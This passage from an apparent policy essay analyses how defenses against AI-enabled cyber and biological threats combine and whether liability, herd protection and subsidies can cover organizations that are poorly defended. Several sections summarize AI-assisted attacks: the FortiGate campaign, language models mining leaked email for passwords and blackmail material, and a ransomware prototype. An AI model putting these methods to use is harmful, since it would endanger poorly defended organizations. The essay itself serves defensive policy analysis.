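In another of Varian's models, a defender tries to prevent a failure and an attacker tries to cause one. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker still keeps trying. An AI that halved both sides' costs would not change which of them has the advantage. But in the weakest-link case, the defender that matters is the one with the highest costs, so giving better AI to well-funded defenders would not be enough.

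### Which rules apply to AI-enabled threats

A shared computer network is mostly a weakest-link system, because one weak password or infected laptop can let in an attacker, who can often move on to other machines. AI agents that can test every machine make it more likely that somebody will find the weak one. The owners can make the network's safety depend less on its weakest machine by dividing the network into sealed sections, so that a break-in exposes only one of them.

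Vaccine design is close to a best-shot problem, because one good design is enough if everybody can use it. Buterin imagines open-source instructions for making a vaccine with equipment found in any modern medical facility. Such instructions would make the best design easier to share, but laboratories may still wait for someone else to pay for finding it. The best-shot model also understates the value of several laboratories trying, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. If five laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%.

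Average effort better describes the air in a city's buildings. Each building with clean air prevents some infections, and one badly ventilated school doesn't cancel the benefit of the others. No single owner can clean the air for the whole city. But free riding may be less severe than the formula predicts, because owners who install filters also protect the people in their own buildings.

When many suppliers screen orders, as with synthetic DNA, they form a weakest-link system, because a dangerous buyer refused by nine companies can go to a tenth. The incentives are worse than in the example of the bank, the university and the clinic, because a supplier may bear almost none of the harm it helps to cause. In Varian's model, a single supplier that puts no value on safety will make no effort, and the whole system then fails. In practice, failure is less certain because the buyer has to find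 that supplier, but voluntary screening still depends on the company least interested in safety.

The way separate defenses combine can change between stages of the same threat. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of two computers communicating over a network. The attacker first targets the less secure computer, which makes this a weakest-link problem. Once both computers are secure, the attacker has to block every route between them. It then becomes a best-shot problem, because one open route is enough to keep the computers in contact.

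In an engineered pandemic, the rule would also change from one stage to the next. Keeping materials from the attacker is a weakest-link task for suppliers. If they fail, identifying the disease and designing a vaccine are best-shot tasks, because one laboratory's success can help everyone. Slowing the spread is then a total-effort task that depends on many people. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042, when air filtering has already cut transmission heavily. Only 60% of people then need to wear masks when an air tester detects the virus, and stay home when they test positive, for the outbreak to shrink. His figures are part of a story, not a forecast, but they show how a total-effort defense can succeed even if many people do nothing.

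Software repair also starts as a best-shot problem, since one company can find a flaw and write the fix for all its users. But each user then has to install the fix, which is a weakest-link problem in an office where one infected computer exposes the rest. Attackers can exploit the delay before installation, as the AI-written attacks on Firefox flaws with public fixes showed. AI will probably help defenders most where one success can serve everyone. At weakest-link stages, it helps only if it reaches the people furthest behind.

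### Liability for hijacked equipment

Buterin proposes making owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment. This would apply to everyone who might be a weak link, including the operators of biological facilities. It addresses a real problem. *Economics*, a textbook chapter on security, compares insecure computers to air pollution because the people who connect them to the internet don't bear the full cost.

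Under total effort, Varian finds that liability works well if it falls on the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply. In the earlier example, the bank would have to pay 20 if the system failed, to cover the losses of the university and the clinic. It would then account for everyone's losses and raise the chance of safety to the best joint level of 96.7%. Under strict liability, the bank pays the university and the clinic however careful it has been. Because their losses are fully covered, they make no effort, which is fine because the bank can do all the work more cheaply. Varian warns that excessive payments could tempt people to seek an injury.

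Strict liability doesn't work in general when security depends on the weakest link, because everyone has to make an effort. Suppose the clinic must pay the bank and the university 10 each if the system fails. The bank and the university would each have 10 whether it failed or not, so they would spend nothing on protection. Even if the clinic secured all its machines, an attacker could get in through the bank.

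Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care, and only a party that falls below it has to compensate the others. If the standard is the best joint level of effort, no party gains by doing less as long as the others comply. The parties also know from the standard what to expect of each other, which helps because a weakest-link group can otherwise settle on too little protection.

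This rule can work even when an owner cannot pay for all the damage. In the example, full damages would be 20, but the clinic would meet the standard if it had only 2 to lose. If it had only 1 to lose, it would fall short, so very poor owners would still be a problem.

Hijacked equipment is close to the weakest-link case, because an AI can often use whichever machine is easiest to take over. So a rule that covers all owners will usually need a standard of due care. Strict liability is easier to defend when victims could not have prevented the harm, because compensating them cannot make them careless.

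Someone still has to set the standard for how secure software must be. A paper described in *On Software Liabilities* finds that every branch of law that might cover faulty software raises the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" It argues that existing guidelines can't settle this because they focus on how developers work rather than how secure the product is. It suggests a standard similar to a building code, based partly on lists of known software defects.

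A court that misjudges the costs can set the wrong standard. If it thought a unit of effort cost the clinic 2 when it actually costs 5, it would require enough effort for an 83.3% chance of safety. The clinic would have to spend about 9.0 for safety worth 8.3 to it, and would be better off leaving the network. A standard that suits a bank may therefore drive out a clinic unless somebody helps the clinic pay.

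The owner may also be the wrong person to hold responsible. *On IoT Devices and Software Liability* describes a law article about attacks made through smart devices, which usually exploit a publicly known flaw that nobody has fixed. The article finds that a device's users can generally seek redress under data protection law but other victims have no equivalent route, and it examines whether the manufacturer should be liable to those victims. A manufacturer can often fix a million devices with one update, which costs far less than having a million owners each protect their own. Holding the owner responsible makes more sense when the manufacturer has provided an update and the owner has failed to install it.

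A standard of care is compatible with decentralized defense, but the court or legislature that sets it normally has no authority abroad. An AI can hijack a machine in a country with no such standard.

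## Whether partial adoption protects those who do not adopt

Some people will refuse a vaccine, and some companies will never install an update, but other people's defenses still affect them. Non-adopters may become safer because fewer of those around them can pass on the harm (herd protection), or less safe because attackers avoid protected targets and turn to unprotected ones (displacement).

Whether partial adoption protects non-adopters depends mainly on whether the attack spreads from victim to victim and whether the attacker can see who is protected. If the attack spreads, everyone who blocks it also keeps it from reaching others through them, so herd protection is likely. If the attacker picks each victim separately, visible defenses show them whom to avoid, while hidden defenses leave them unsure whether any given attack will work and may deter them from attacking anyone.

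### Testing Buterin's pandemic

Infectious disease is the standard example of herd protection. Let *R* be the average number of people one case infects. Suppose a share *p* of the population adopts a measure that cuts both the chance of catching the disease and the chance of passing it on by a proportion *e*. If people mix evenly, *R* becomes

*R*[1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *e*)²]

The term 1 − *p* is the share of people who do not adopt the measure. The effect of the measure is squared because the disease has to get past it twice, once to infect an adopter and again to spread from that person. The outbreak dies out if the result is below 1.

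In Buterin's 2042 story, air filtering and 60% compliance with masks and staying home end an outbreak within two months. Twenty years earlier, the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid. Buterin doesn't give figures for how much filtering cut transmission or how well the other precautions worked, so the table shows what 60% compliance would achieve for some illustrative values.

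| *R* after air filtering | *R* with an 80% effective measure | *R* with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| 3.75 | 1.59 | 1.50 |

The story works if filtering has already brought *R* down to 2, but not if it has brought it only to 3. Above 2.5, even perfect protection for 60% of people would not end the outbreak, because the other 40% can sustain it among themselves. The last row uses the *R* that better air alone would leave in Buterin's response to *AI 2027*. At that level, about 76% of people would have to use an 80% effective measure to end the outbreak. Persuading more people would help much more than giving better masks to those who already wear them.

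Precautions may reduce the chance of catching the disease and the chance of passing it on by different amounts, since staying home when ill protects only other people. This makes little difference here. If the reductions were 50% and 90% respectively, an *R* of 2 would fall to 0.86 instead of 0.85.

The assumption that people mix evenly matters more. If the 40% who ignore the precautions met only one another, each case among them would still infect two people, and the outbreak would grow in that group. A country can therefore average 60% adoption and still have towns or communities with no herd protection.

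People who don't adopt can benefit from others' adoption even when it doesn't stop the outbreak. Suppose *R* is 3 after filtering and infection gives lasting immunity. The standard epidemic model predicts that about 94% of people would eventually catch the disease if nobody took precautions. If 60% adopted the 80% effective measure, about 41% of the others would catch it, along with 10% of the adopters.

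Unlike masks, air filters in shared buildings give everyone who enters the same protection, without needing each visitor's cooperation. If a share *s* of infections happens in those buildings and filters prevent a proportion *f* of them, *R* becomes *R*(1 − *sf*). Suppose 70% of infections happen there and filters prevent 80% of those. An *R* of 5 would fall to 2.2, and 60% compliance with the 80% effective measure would then bring it to 0.93. An *R* of 15 would fall only to 6.6, which is far too high for 60% compliance to bring it below 1. Filters in shared buildings also do not prevent infections in private homes that lack them.

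### Hidden and visible protection against car theft

Car theft offers unusually good evidence about attackers who choose their victims. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had one, so installing it did not make that car less likely to be stolen. Any fall in the overall theft rate therefore benefited other owners too.

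Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that where the Lojack tracker was available, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state, while other crimes did not change appreciably. They estimated that every three trackers installed in central cities prevented one theft a year, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). The summary also reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after the tracker arrived, though other changes may have contributed.

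*Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) reports that only about 1.5 to 2% of cars had trackers in the areas studied. Such a small share could have a large effect because thieves and the workshops that dismantle stolen cars handle many vehicles. If 2% of cars have trackers, a workshop that takes in 50 stolen cars has a 64% chance of receiving at least one with a tracker. The police can then find the workshop as well as the car. In Los Angeles alone, trackers led to the breakup of 53 workshops.

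Buyers had too little reason to provide this protection for everyone else. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an extra tracker in a high-crime area produced benefits to society worth up to 15 times its cost, but that its owner received less than a tenth of those benefits. Some insurers gave discounts, but these were much too small to make up the difference.

The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford installed it in certain new models in four states and advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurance reports from 1999 to 2004 to measure the program's effect. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the program, which offset about 18% of the reduction. He found no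 clear shift to other models, probably because many thieves wanted parts for particular cars. His estimates were sensitive to the data and method, and his 2008 draft had concluded that displacement offset most of the reduction.

A European Union rule provides evidence on a larger scale. From October 1998, every new car sold in the EU had to have an electronic immobilizer, which stops a thief from starting the engine without the key. Thieves couldn't see the device but could guess from a car's age whether it had one. In a draft paper, *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used Dutch records from 1995 to 2008 to compare thefts of cars made before and after the change. They found that theft shifted substantially to older cars during the first ten years but still fell overall, by about 50% in the draft and 40% in the published version, *The engine immobiliser*. Preventing one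 theft required fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or about €1,700.

In both cases, visible or predictable protection reduced theft overall, even though it shifted some thefts onto other people. That is a good result for car theft, but it would be little comfort if a single successful attack were catastrophic. Burglar alarms are also popular, but Van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that they reduce burglary by themselves.

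### When enough adopters persuade the rest

Other people's defenses also affect whether one's own are worth having. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models this with airlines that can pay to screen the bags they check in. This screening misses bombs in bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred through Frankfurt to London.

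Their example uses unrealistically high probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple. An airline that doesn't screen bags has a 20% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in its own bags. A partner that doesn't screen also has a 10% chance of passing it a bomb. Losing a plane costs 1,000, and screening costs 185. If the partner screens, the airline's own screening prevents an expected loss of 200, so it is worth the cost. If the partner doesn't, the airline's screening prevents an expected loss of only 180, which is less than it costs, because a bomb from the partner might destroy the plane anyway.

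Each airline will therefore screen if and only if the other does. It is stable for both to screen or for neither to, even though each airline loses 280 on average when neither screens and pays only 185 when both do. Each needs some assurance that the other will screen.

Vaccination creates the opposite incentive. When most people are vaccinated, the remaining few have less reason to bother, because they are unlikely to meet anyone infectious. Other defenses combine these effects in different ways:

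| Defense | Effect on those without it | Effect on their reason to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Safer | Weaker |
| Baggage screening | Safer | Stronger |
| Visible burglar alarm | Less safe | Stronger |
| Hidden car tracker | Safer | Weaker |

Kunreuther and Heal discuss the incentives for vaccines, screening and alarms. The entry for trackers is an inference: when thefts fall, an owner has less to gain from a device that recovers stolen cars.

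When adoption gives others more reason to adopt, a group can reach a tipping point. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives an example with three airlines. Screening costs two of them 85 each. The third is much more likely to pass a bomb on to another airline, and while it doesn't screen, screening is worth no more than 75 to either of the others. If a subsidy or a rule leads the third airline to screen, the value to each of the others rises to at least 90, and both start screening without further pressure.

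The change can also cascade. If screening costs one of the two airlines 85 and the other 95, the one with the lower cost starts first. The other then faces no danger from transferred bags, so screening is worth 100 to it, more than the 95 it costs, and it joins too. When each party is equally likely to pass its risk to any of the others, the smallest group that can lead the rest to adopt consists of those that impose the greatest risks on others. A government or trade association might therefore get everyone to adopt by concentrating on a few careless firms.

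Adoption by some can tip others into adopting only if the cost falls within a certain range. In the two-airline example, the partner's decision affects whether an airline should screen only if screening costs between 180 and 200. Above 200, screening costs more than it is worth even if the partner screens.

The range is much wider for computer networks, because a virus can damage every machine, whereas a bomb destroys one plane. Suppose protection stops attacks from outside the network but not from other machines on it, and each unprotected neighbor has a 10% chance of infecting a given computer. Protecting that computer is then worth 35% as much with ten unprotected neighbors as it would be with none, and 0.5% as much with fifty. Almost nobody would pay for protection in such a network unless they expected most others to buy it too.

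Displacement can make tipping easier. Heal and Kunreuther point out that when some airlines improve their security, terrorists become more likely to attack the others, which then have a stronger reason to improve their own. This stronger incentive helps only if those airlines can afford the improvements.

### The same distinction in software

A self-spreading computer virus behaves much like a disease. Many viruses send themselves to every address in an infected machine's address book, so each machine that blocks the virus also protects its contacts. But an infected machine may expose far more machines than a sick person exposes people. If each infected machine would otherwise infect 100 others, even a perfect patch would have to reach more than 99% of machines to end the outbreak. Lower coverage would still slow the spread and give owners of unpatched machines more time to act.

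A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that a criminal controls remotely. Whether securing some machines shrinks the botnet depends on how many the criminal needs. If the criminal takes every vulnerable machine, securing half of them halves the botnet and helps the websites it would have attacked. If the criminal needs only 10,000 machines and a million are vulnerable, securing half of the million leaves the botnet the same size, and the criminal takes all 10,000 from the unsecured half.

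Targeted extortion is closer to car theft. A gang that breaks into companies and demands money can skip one with obviously strong security and attack another. Displacement might be greater than in Mexico, where thieves wanted particular models, because an extortionist can target any company that can pay. Backups that the gang can't see may instead help protect companies without them. If many victims can restore their files and refuse to pay, the average attack earns less, which makes extortion less attractive.

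When a supplier repairs a shared piece of software, it can protect everyone who receives the update. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, which helped users who had never heard of the model. But models such as GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn a public fix into a working attack, so a repair can also leave people who haven't yet received it in more danger than before.

The Firefox cases come from real software, but they measure repairs and the cost of attacks, not how many non-adopters became safer or less safe. Heal and Kunreuther's results for computers come from a model. The argument that herd protection and displacement occur in software therefore relies more on reasoning than the same argument about car theft does.

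### When an attacker can test every target

Displacement happens because attackers have limited time. Suppose 200 companies have weak security and a gang can successfully attack 50 of them a year. If 100 of the companies improve their defenses, the gang still finds 50 victims, and the yearly risk to each remaining weak company doubles from 25% to 50%. Now suppose AI lets the gang successfully attack every weak company. When 100 of them improve their defenses, the number of victims falls from 200 to 100. The remaining 100 would have been attacked either way, so their risk does not rise.

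If attackers could test targets with little money or effort, displacement would therefore fall, but weak targets would also lose the safety they get from being numerous. Some displacement would remain if another part of the crime, such as negotiating a ransom, still took people's time.

AI could also weaken herd protection against self-spreading attacks. A virus that can look for a different flaw on each machine will infect some machines on which the first flaw has been fixed. If this cut a defense's effectiveness from 80% to 50%, and each infected machine would otherwise infect two others, the share of owners who must adopt the defense to stop the outbreak would rise from 52% to 67%.

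Hidden defenses have a similar problem, because an attacker who can test targets unnoticed can find out which are protected. Silent alarms are different, since testing sets them off. If 2% of targets had one, an attacker who tested 500 targets would be almost certain to trigger at least one. But Lojack deterred thieves because the police followed the signal and made arrests, and an AI-run attack from another country may not lead to an arrest. Even then, an alarm can protect people who don't have one if it reveals how the attack works and somebody uses that to fix the software they share.

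## Organizations that cannot afford to defend themselves

Many of the weak targets that cheap AI attacks would expose lack the resources to strengthen their defenses. Wendy Nather, a security specialist, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level of resources below which an organization cannot protect itself effectively. SC Media's *Influencer Wendy Nather* dates the term to 2011.

Nather had once taken a state government job in Texas with a security budget of zero and no staff. But as she told O’Donnell-Welch in *Q&A*, an interview for the security site Decipher, money is only one of four things an organization may lack:

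- **Money** pays for tools and staff. TechSmart reports her example of a retailer with a small profit margin, which can't realistically spend as much on security as a larger company.
- **Expertise** means having people who know what to buy and how to use it.
- **The ability to act** on advice may be missing even when the organization understands the advice and can pay for it. A hospital may have to remove the login check from a machine so that staff can reach it in an emergency.
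- **Influence** means being able to make suppliers improve their products. A small customer usually has very little.

Filling one gap may achieve nothing while another remains. Nather points out that a scanner that finds software flaws is of little use to an organization that cannot change the software. An organization's size is an imperfect guide to whether it can defend itself. In *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line*, Joe Levy of the security company Sophos puts some global enterprises below the line and some 200-person manufacturers above it.

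### Who falls below the line

The line is not a fixed budget, so surveys can only approximate it through questions about particular protections. Two British government departments, DSIT and the Home Office, commissioned the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. The random sample included micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees.

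| Size of business | Trained staff in security in the past year | Reviewed the risks from immediate suppliers | Had an outside security provider | Noticed a breach or attack in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 14% | 12% | 44% | 42% |
| Small | 33% | 22% | 64% | 46% |
| Medium | 54% | 30% | 70% | 65% |
| Large | 84% | 48% | 42% | 69% |

The person responsible for security had an IT job in only 3% of micro businesses. Just 24% of all businesses and 13% of charities had protections in all five areas that the government's basic security certificate covers. Businesses can report only the attacks they notice, so the last column doesn't show that small businesses are safer.

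The government surveyed schools and colleges separately, with a sample that included 273 primary and 222 secondary schools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Education Sector Faces Surge in Cyber Breaches Despite Stable National Threat Levels*. The survey does not cover public hospitals or local councils. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems with too little defense, but give no figures.

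The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), produced with the consultancy Accenture, surveyed business and security leaders internationally. Among nonprofit organizations, 37% rated their own resilience to attack as insufficient, compared with 23% in the public sector and 11% in the private sector. Some 65% of organizations in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 63% in sub-Saharan Africa, said they lacked the people and skills they needed. These are self-assessments, and they probably miss the smallest organizations. The Forum's "small" category includes any employer with up to 1,000 employees.

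Small companies also fear attacks more than the typical loss would justify. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 57% of small and medium-sized businesses said a security problem would probably put them out of business. But in the British survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0, and for micro and small businesses, the costliest 5% of these incidents cost at least £4,000. Both findings can be true because most incidents are minor and the British survey is too small to measure rare disasters well.

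### Why small targets become worth attacking

A criminal who wants money has a reason to attack when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and costs $1,000. Only targets worth more than $100,000 are then worth attacking. If the cost falls to $10, that threshold falls to $1,000, and defenders would have to cut the chance of success to 0.01% to bring it back up to $100,000.

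Attackers also have to recover the cost of finding a flaw. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing a way to use it. This explains why criminals prefer popular software even though it is better protected. Suppose they can earn $1 from each user. If they spend $1 million developing an attack on a program with ten million users, they make a profit of $9 million. If they spend $50,000 on a program with 10,000 users, they lose $40,000. If AI cuts that $50,000 to $1,000, they make a profit of $9,000 and can do the same with thousands of other obscure programs.

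AI can also increase what criminals gain from each victim. Ordinary ransomware locks every victim's files and demands payment, because studying each victim would take too long. Carlini and his colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, and made fewer mistakes. It also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Searching the emails cost roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, so in 2025 the extra information was not always worth the price.

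A laboratory prototype described in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) used about $0.70 worth of AI for each complete run. At a 1% chance of success, a $70 ransom would be enough to cover the AI cost. But a criminal must also collect the ransom and hide the money, and if those steps still take people's time, very small victims may remain unprofitable.

Unreliable AI is less of a problem for attackers than for defenders. Carlini and his colleagues note that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. A defender whose AI wrongly shuts down a clinic's computers 10% of the time would soon stop using it.

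This reasoning applies to criminals who want money. A saboteur may care more about disruption than about what the victim can pay, so a poor public utility can be a valuable target. The World Economic Forum reports that in April 2025 an attacker hacked a Norwegian hydropower dam and opened a floodgate for four hours.

### Evidence from 2026

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's security team, describes the clearest case of AI extending an attacker's reach. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect organizations' networks, in more than 55 countries. The attacker got in through login pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, with no second check on the user's identity, and didn't exploit any flaws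 in the devices.

Amazon thought the attacker was one person or a small group with limited technical skill, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*. At several victims, the attacker stole password databases and tried to get into the backup systems, possibly to prepare for ransomware. The case is strong evidence that AI lets attackers with little skill reach many careless targets, but weaker evidence about small organizations, because a count of devices doesn't show how large their owners were.

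Statistics disagree on whether ransomware is increasing. Fortinet, which makes FortiGate devices, counted 7,831 confirmed victims worldwide in its 2026 report, up from about 1,600, according to Manila Bulletin's *The Fortinet 2026 report reveals surge in AI enabled cybercrime* (2026). In the British survey, the share of businesses reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%, while the share reporting any breach or attack stayed at 43%. Fortinet sells security products, and its count doesn't show how many of the attacks relied on AI. The British survey has a better sample, but it ended in December 2025, before the FortiGate campaign and the release of Mythos.

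At least once, AI-run attacks have reached large numbers of badly protected organizations, but there is no good evidence yet of widespread attacks on small ones. The economic argument gives reason to expect them, especially as AI gets cheaper.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

When a software maker announces a flaw, attackers race to use it before users install the fix. Fortinet reports that for critical outbreaks, the time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen from 4.76 days in earlier reports to between 24 and 48 hours. Attackers were trying to use one flaw, React2Shell, within hours. These figures cover flaws that attackers rushed to use, so attackers probably take longer to exploit ordinary ones.

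Few organizations plan to move that fast. In the British survey, 34% of businesses and 20% of charities had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Medium and large businesses were more likely than average to have one. A policy doesn't show how long installation takes. But even an organization that always takes 14 days is now open to attack for 12 or 13 days, up from about nine. One that takes four days used to finish just in time and is now exposed for two or three.

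The maker needs time to write the fix, too, and AI may slow that work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a flood of convincing but false reports of flaws. A language model can write one in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to check it. Volunteers maintain much of the software that others rely on. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the example of FFmpeg, a free program behind much online video, in *It’s the End of the Internet as We Know It* (2026). He writes that Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that other automated tools had missed five million times. The maintainers fixed that flaw, but a small team can handle only so many reports, true or false.

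Some equipment will never get security fixes. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier notes that many systems can't be updated and many others aren't, and he thinks flaws are easier to find and exploit than to find and fix. A hospital with an old scanner can replace it or cut it off from the rest of the network. Replacing it takes money, and isolating it takes expertise and the freedom to change how the hospital works. A poorly funded organization may have none of these.

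### Protection built in by the maker

Manufacturers can protect customers who know nothing about security by shipping products with safe settings. If the FortiGate devices had refused any remote login without a second check, a guessed password would not have been enough to get in. Krikorian wants the same protection for people who use AI to write their own software, such as a shop owner who asks for an inventory system. He argues that she shouldn't need a model like Mythos to defend herself, because the AI that writes the code should also secure it.

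The maker pays first and probably passes the cost on, but each customer's share can be tiny. Spending an extra $1 million on engineering a device that sells 500,000 units adds $2 to the cost of each. The customer depends on the maker no more than before. Getting the maker to do it is difficult. In the British survey, 69% of large businesses gave security a lot of weight when buying software, compared with 22% of businesses overall. Many of the others trusted established companies. Small customers therefore put little pressure on makers, which strengthens the case for making manufacturers liable for attacks through their devices.

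Automatic updates close much of the patching gap without any effort from the user. The maker pays to write and distribute the fixes, and the user puts up with restarts and the occasional program that stops working. A clinic may have good reason to refuse an update that could interrupt treatment, so automatic updates don't solve Nather's third problem. Users also depend on the maker for as long as they keep the product. Their protection starts to weaken when the maker ends support, and a faulty update can reach every customer at once.

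Free software needs a different source of money, because its makers often have nothing to sell. Krikorian thinks the companies that build products on it should pay its maintainers and lend them engineers. But each company can save money by letting the others pay.

### Outside help

A managed security service watches many customers' computers and responds to attacks for them. Sharing staff makes this much cheaper than hiring them. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time employees. If each costs $100,000 a year, the total is $420,000, which few small businesses could pay. Two hundred customers could share it for $2,100 each, although one person couldn't help them all if an automated attack hit them together. (These figures are illustrative.)

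Almost half of British businesses already have an outside security provider, and among micro businesses the share rose from 39% to 44% in a year. Levy, whose company sells such services, estimates that fewer than 35,000 of the world's 359 million businesses employ a chief information security officer. He argues that a provider's AI can make many of that officer's decisions, and that it can learn from an attack on one customer how to protect the rest. He gives no prices, so it's hard to tell how many of the poorest organizations could afford such a service.

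This remedy can create more new dependence than any of the others. A provider may need control over its customers' machines, so a criminal who breaks into the provider could reach all of those machines. Customers are badly placed to judge that risk, since only 12% of micro businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers. The arrangement still counts as decentralized defense, because the provider has no say over who may have AI and customers can leave. But if a handful of companies defended millions of organizations, their failures would matter almost as much as those of a central authority.

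Volunteers can help organizations that could never pay for security. The World Economic Forum describes CyberPeace Builders, a program that matches skilled volunteers with nonprofits. Donors may pay for the coordination, and the arrangement does little to tie the organization to a supplier. A volunteer can turn on two-step login or set up backups in an afternoon, but volunteers are less suited to watching for intruders every night, and someone still has to look after the system once the volunteer leaves. The Forum says no single program of this kind can meet worldwide demand.

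AI companies can also give their tools away or subsidize them. Anthropic committed $100 million in Mythos credits to Project Glasswing, whose members Krikorian describes as more than 50 of the world's largest organizations. It also committed $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. A school that relied on such a tool could lose it if the company ended the subsidy, or if a government ordered the company to withdraw the model, as happened in June 2026. The school could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but someone there would have to know how.

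### Whether cheap expertise reaches the poor

Schneier expects AI to favor defenders in the end. Software makers will use it to find and fix flaws before release, so attackers will have fewer left to find. Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until it breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. If organizations that cannot defend themselves mainly lack expert knowledge, a cheap AI that has it could enable many of them to do so.

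The first beneficiaries have mostly been organizations that could already easily afford to defend themselves. In the Forum's survey, 77% of organizations used AI for security, but adoption was higher among companies with large revenues than among small companies, governments and nonprofits. More than half of all respondents cited a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and OpenAI's security grants important but insufficient, and want similar help for schools, hospitals and small businesses.

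Small organizations gain more than the value of the credits suggests, because some recipients make widely used software. When Mozilla repaired Firefox, for example, a village school with automatic updates got the same fixes as a bank. Giving the best tools to large software makers first can therefore be a sensible way to help organizations with little money. It doesn't help with a school's own weak passwords, a program that a local contractor wrote for it, or a machine whose maker has gone out of business.

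Organizations also don't always act on cheap advice. Requiring a second check at login is standard advice, and it would have made the FortiGate attacker's guessed passwords much less useful. The share of British micro businesses that require one rose from 35% to 43% in the latest survey, but over the same year, the share of small businesses that had assessed their security risks fell from 48% to 41%.

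## The coordination that defense itself needs

Premise 4 is that defense needs no new central power. Whether that is true depends on what kind of coordination defenders need and how much power it gives the coordinator. A clinic can install a security fix without anyone's permission, but first somebody has to tell it which flaw the fix repairs. A DNA supplier achieves little by refusing a dangerous order if a competitor fills it.

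An organization that coordinates defenders gives them shared names, warnings or minimum standards. Unlike an authority that licenses AI models, it usually can't stop anyone from obtaining a technology. The distinction is not always sharp, because some defenses work by refusing customers.

Defenders can coordinate in three ways:

- **Voluntary standards.** The parties agree on a common practice, and nobody punishes those who ignore it.
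- **Market chokepoints.** A company or a large buyer controls something that others need, and attaches conditions to it.
- **Legal mandates.** A state requires the practice and punishes those who don't follow it.

Voluntary standards, market chokepoints, and mandates differ most in how they affect the party least willing to cooperate. That party can ignore a voluntary standard, but a market chokepoint can cut it off from its customers. A mandate can shut it down, but usually only within one country.

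### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA from specialized companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and investigate any match before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening appeals to opponents of AI restrictions because it works the same way whether the buyer had help from an AI, a textbook or nobody.

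Gene synthesis companies started screening orders before governments told them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. Many suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with a common screening protocol.

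Each consortium member pays for its own screening. Gammack, an executive at one of these companies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. A competitor that skips it may win the order. Gammack calls the consortium useful but "largely an honor system", and asks Congress to regulate his industry.

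It's hard to say how much of the market screens. The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but that is the industry's own figure, and it measures capacity rather than the number of companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that China has about 34% of the world's suppliers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, aims by 2030 for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets don't show how many suppliers do so today.

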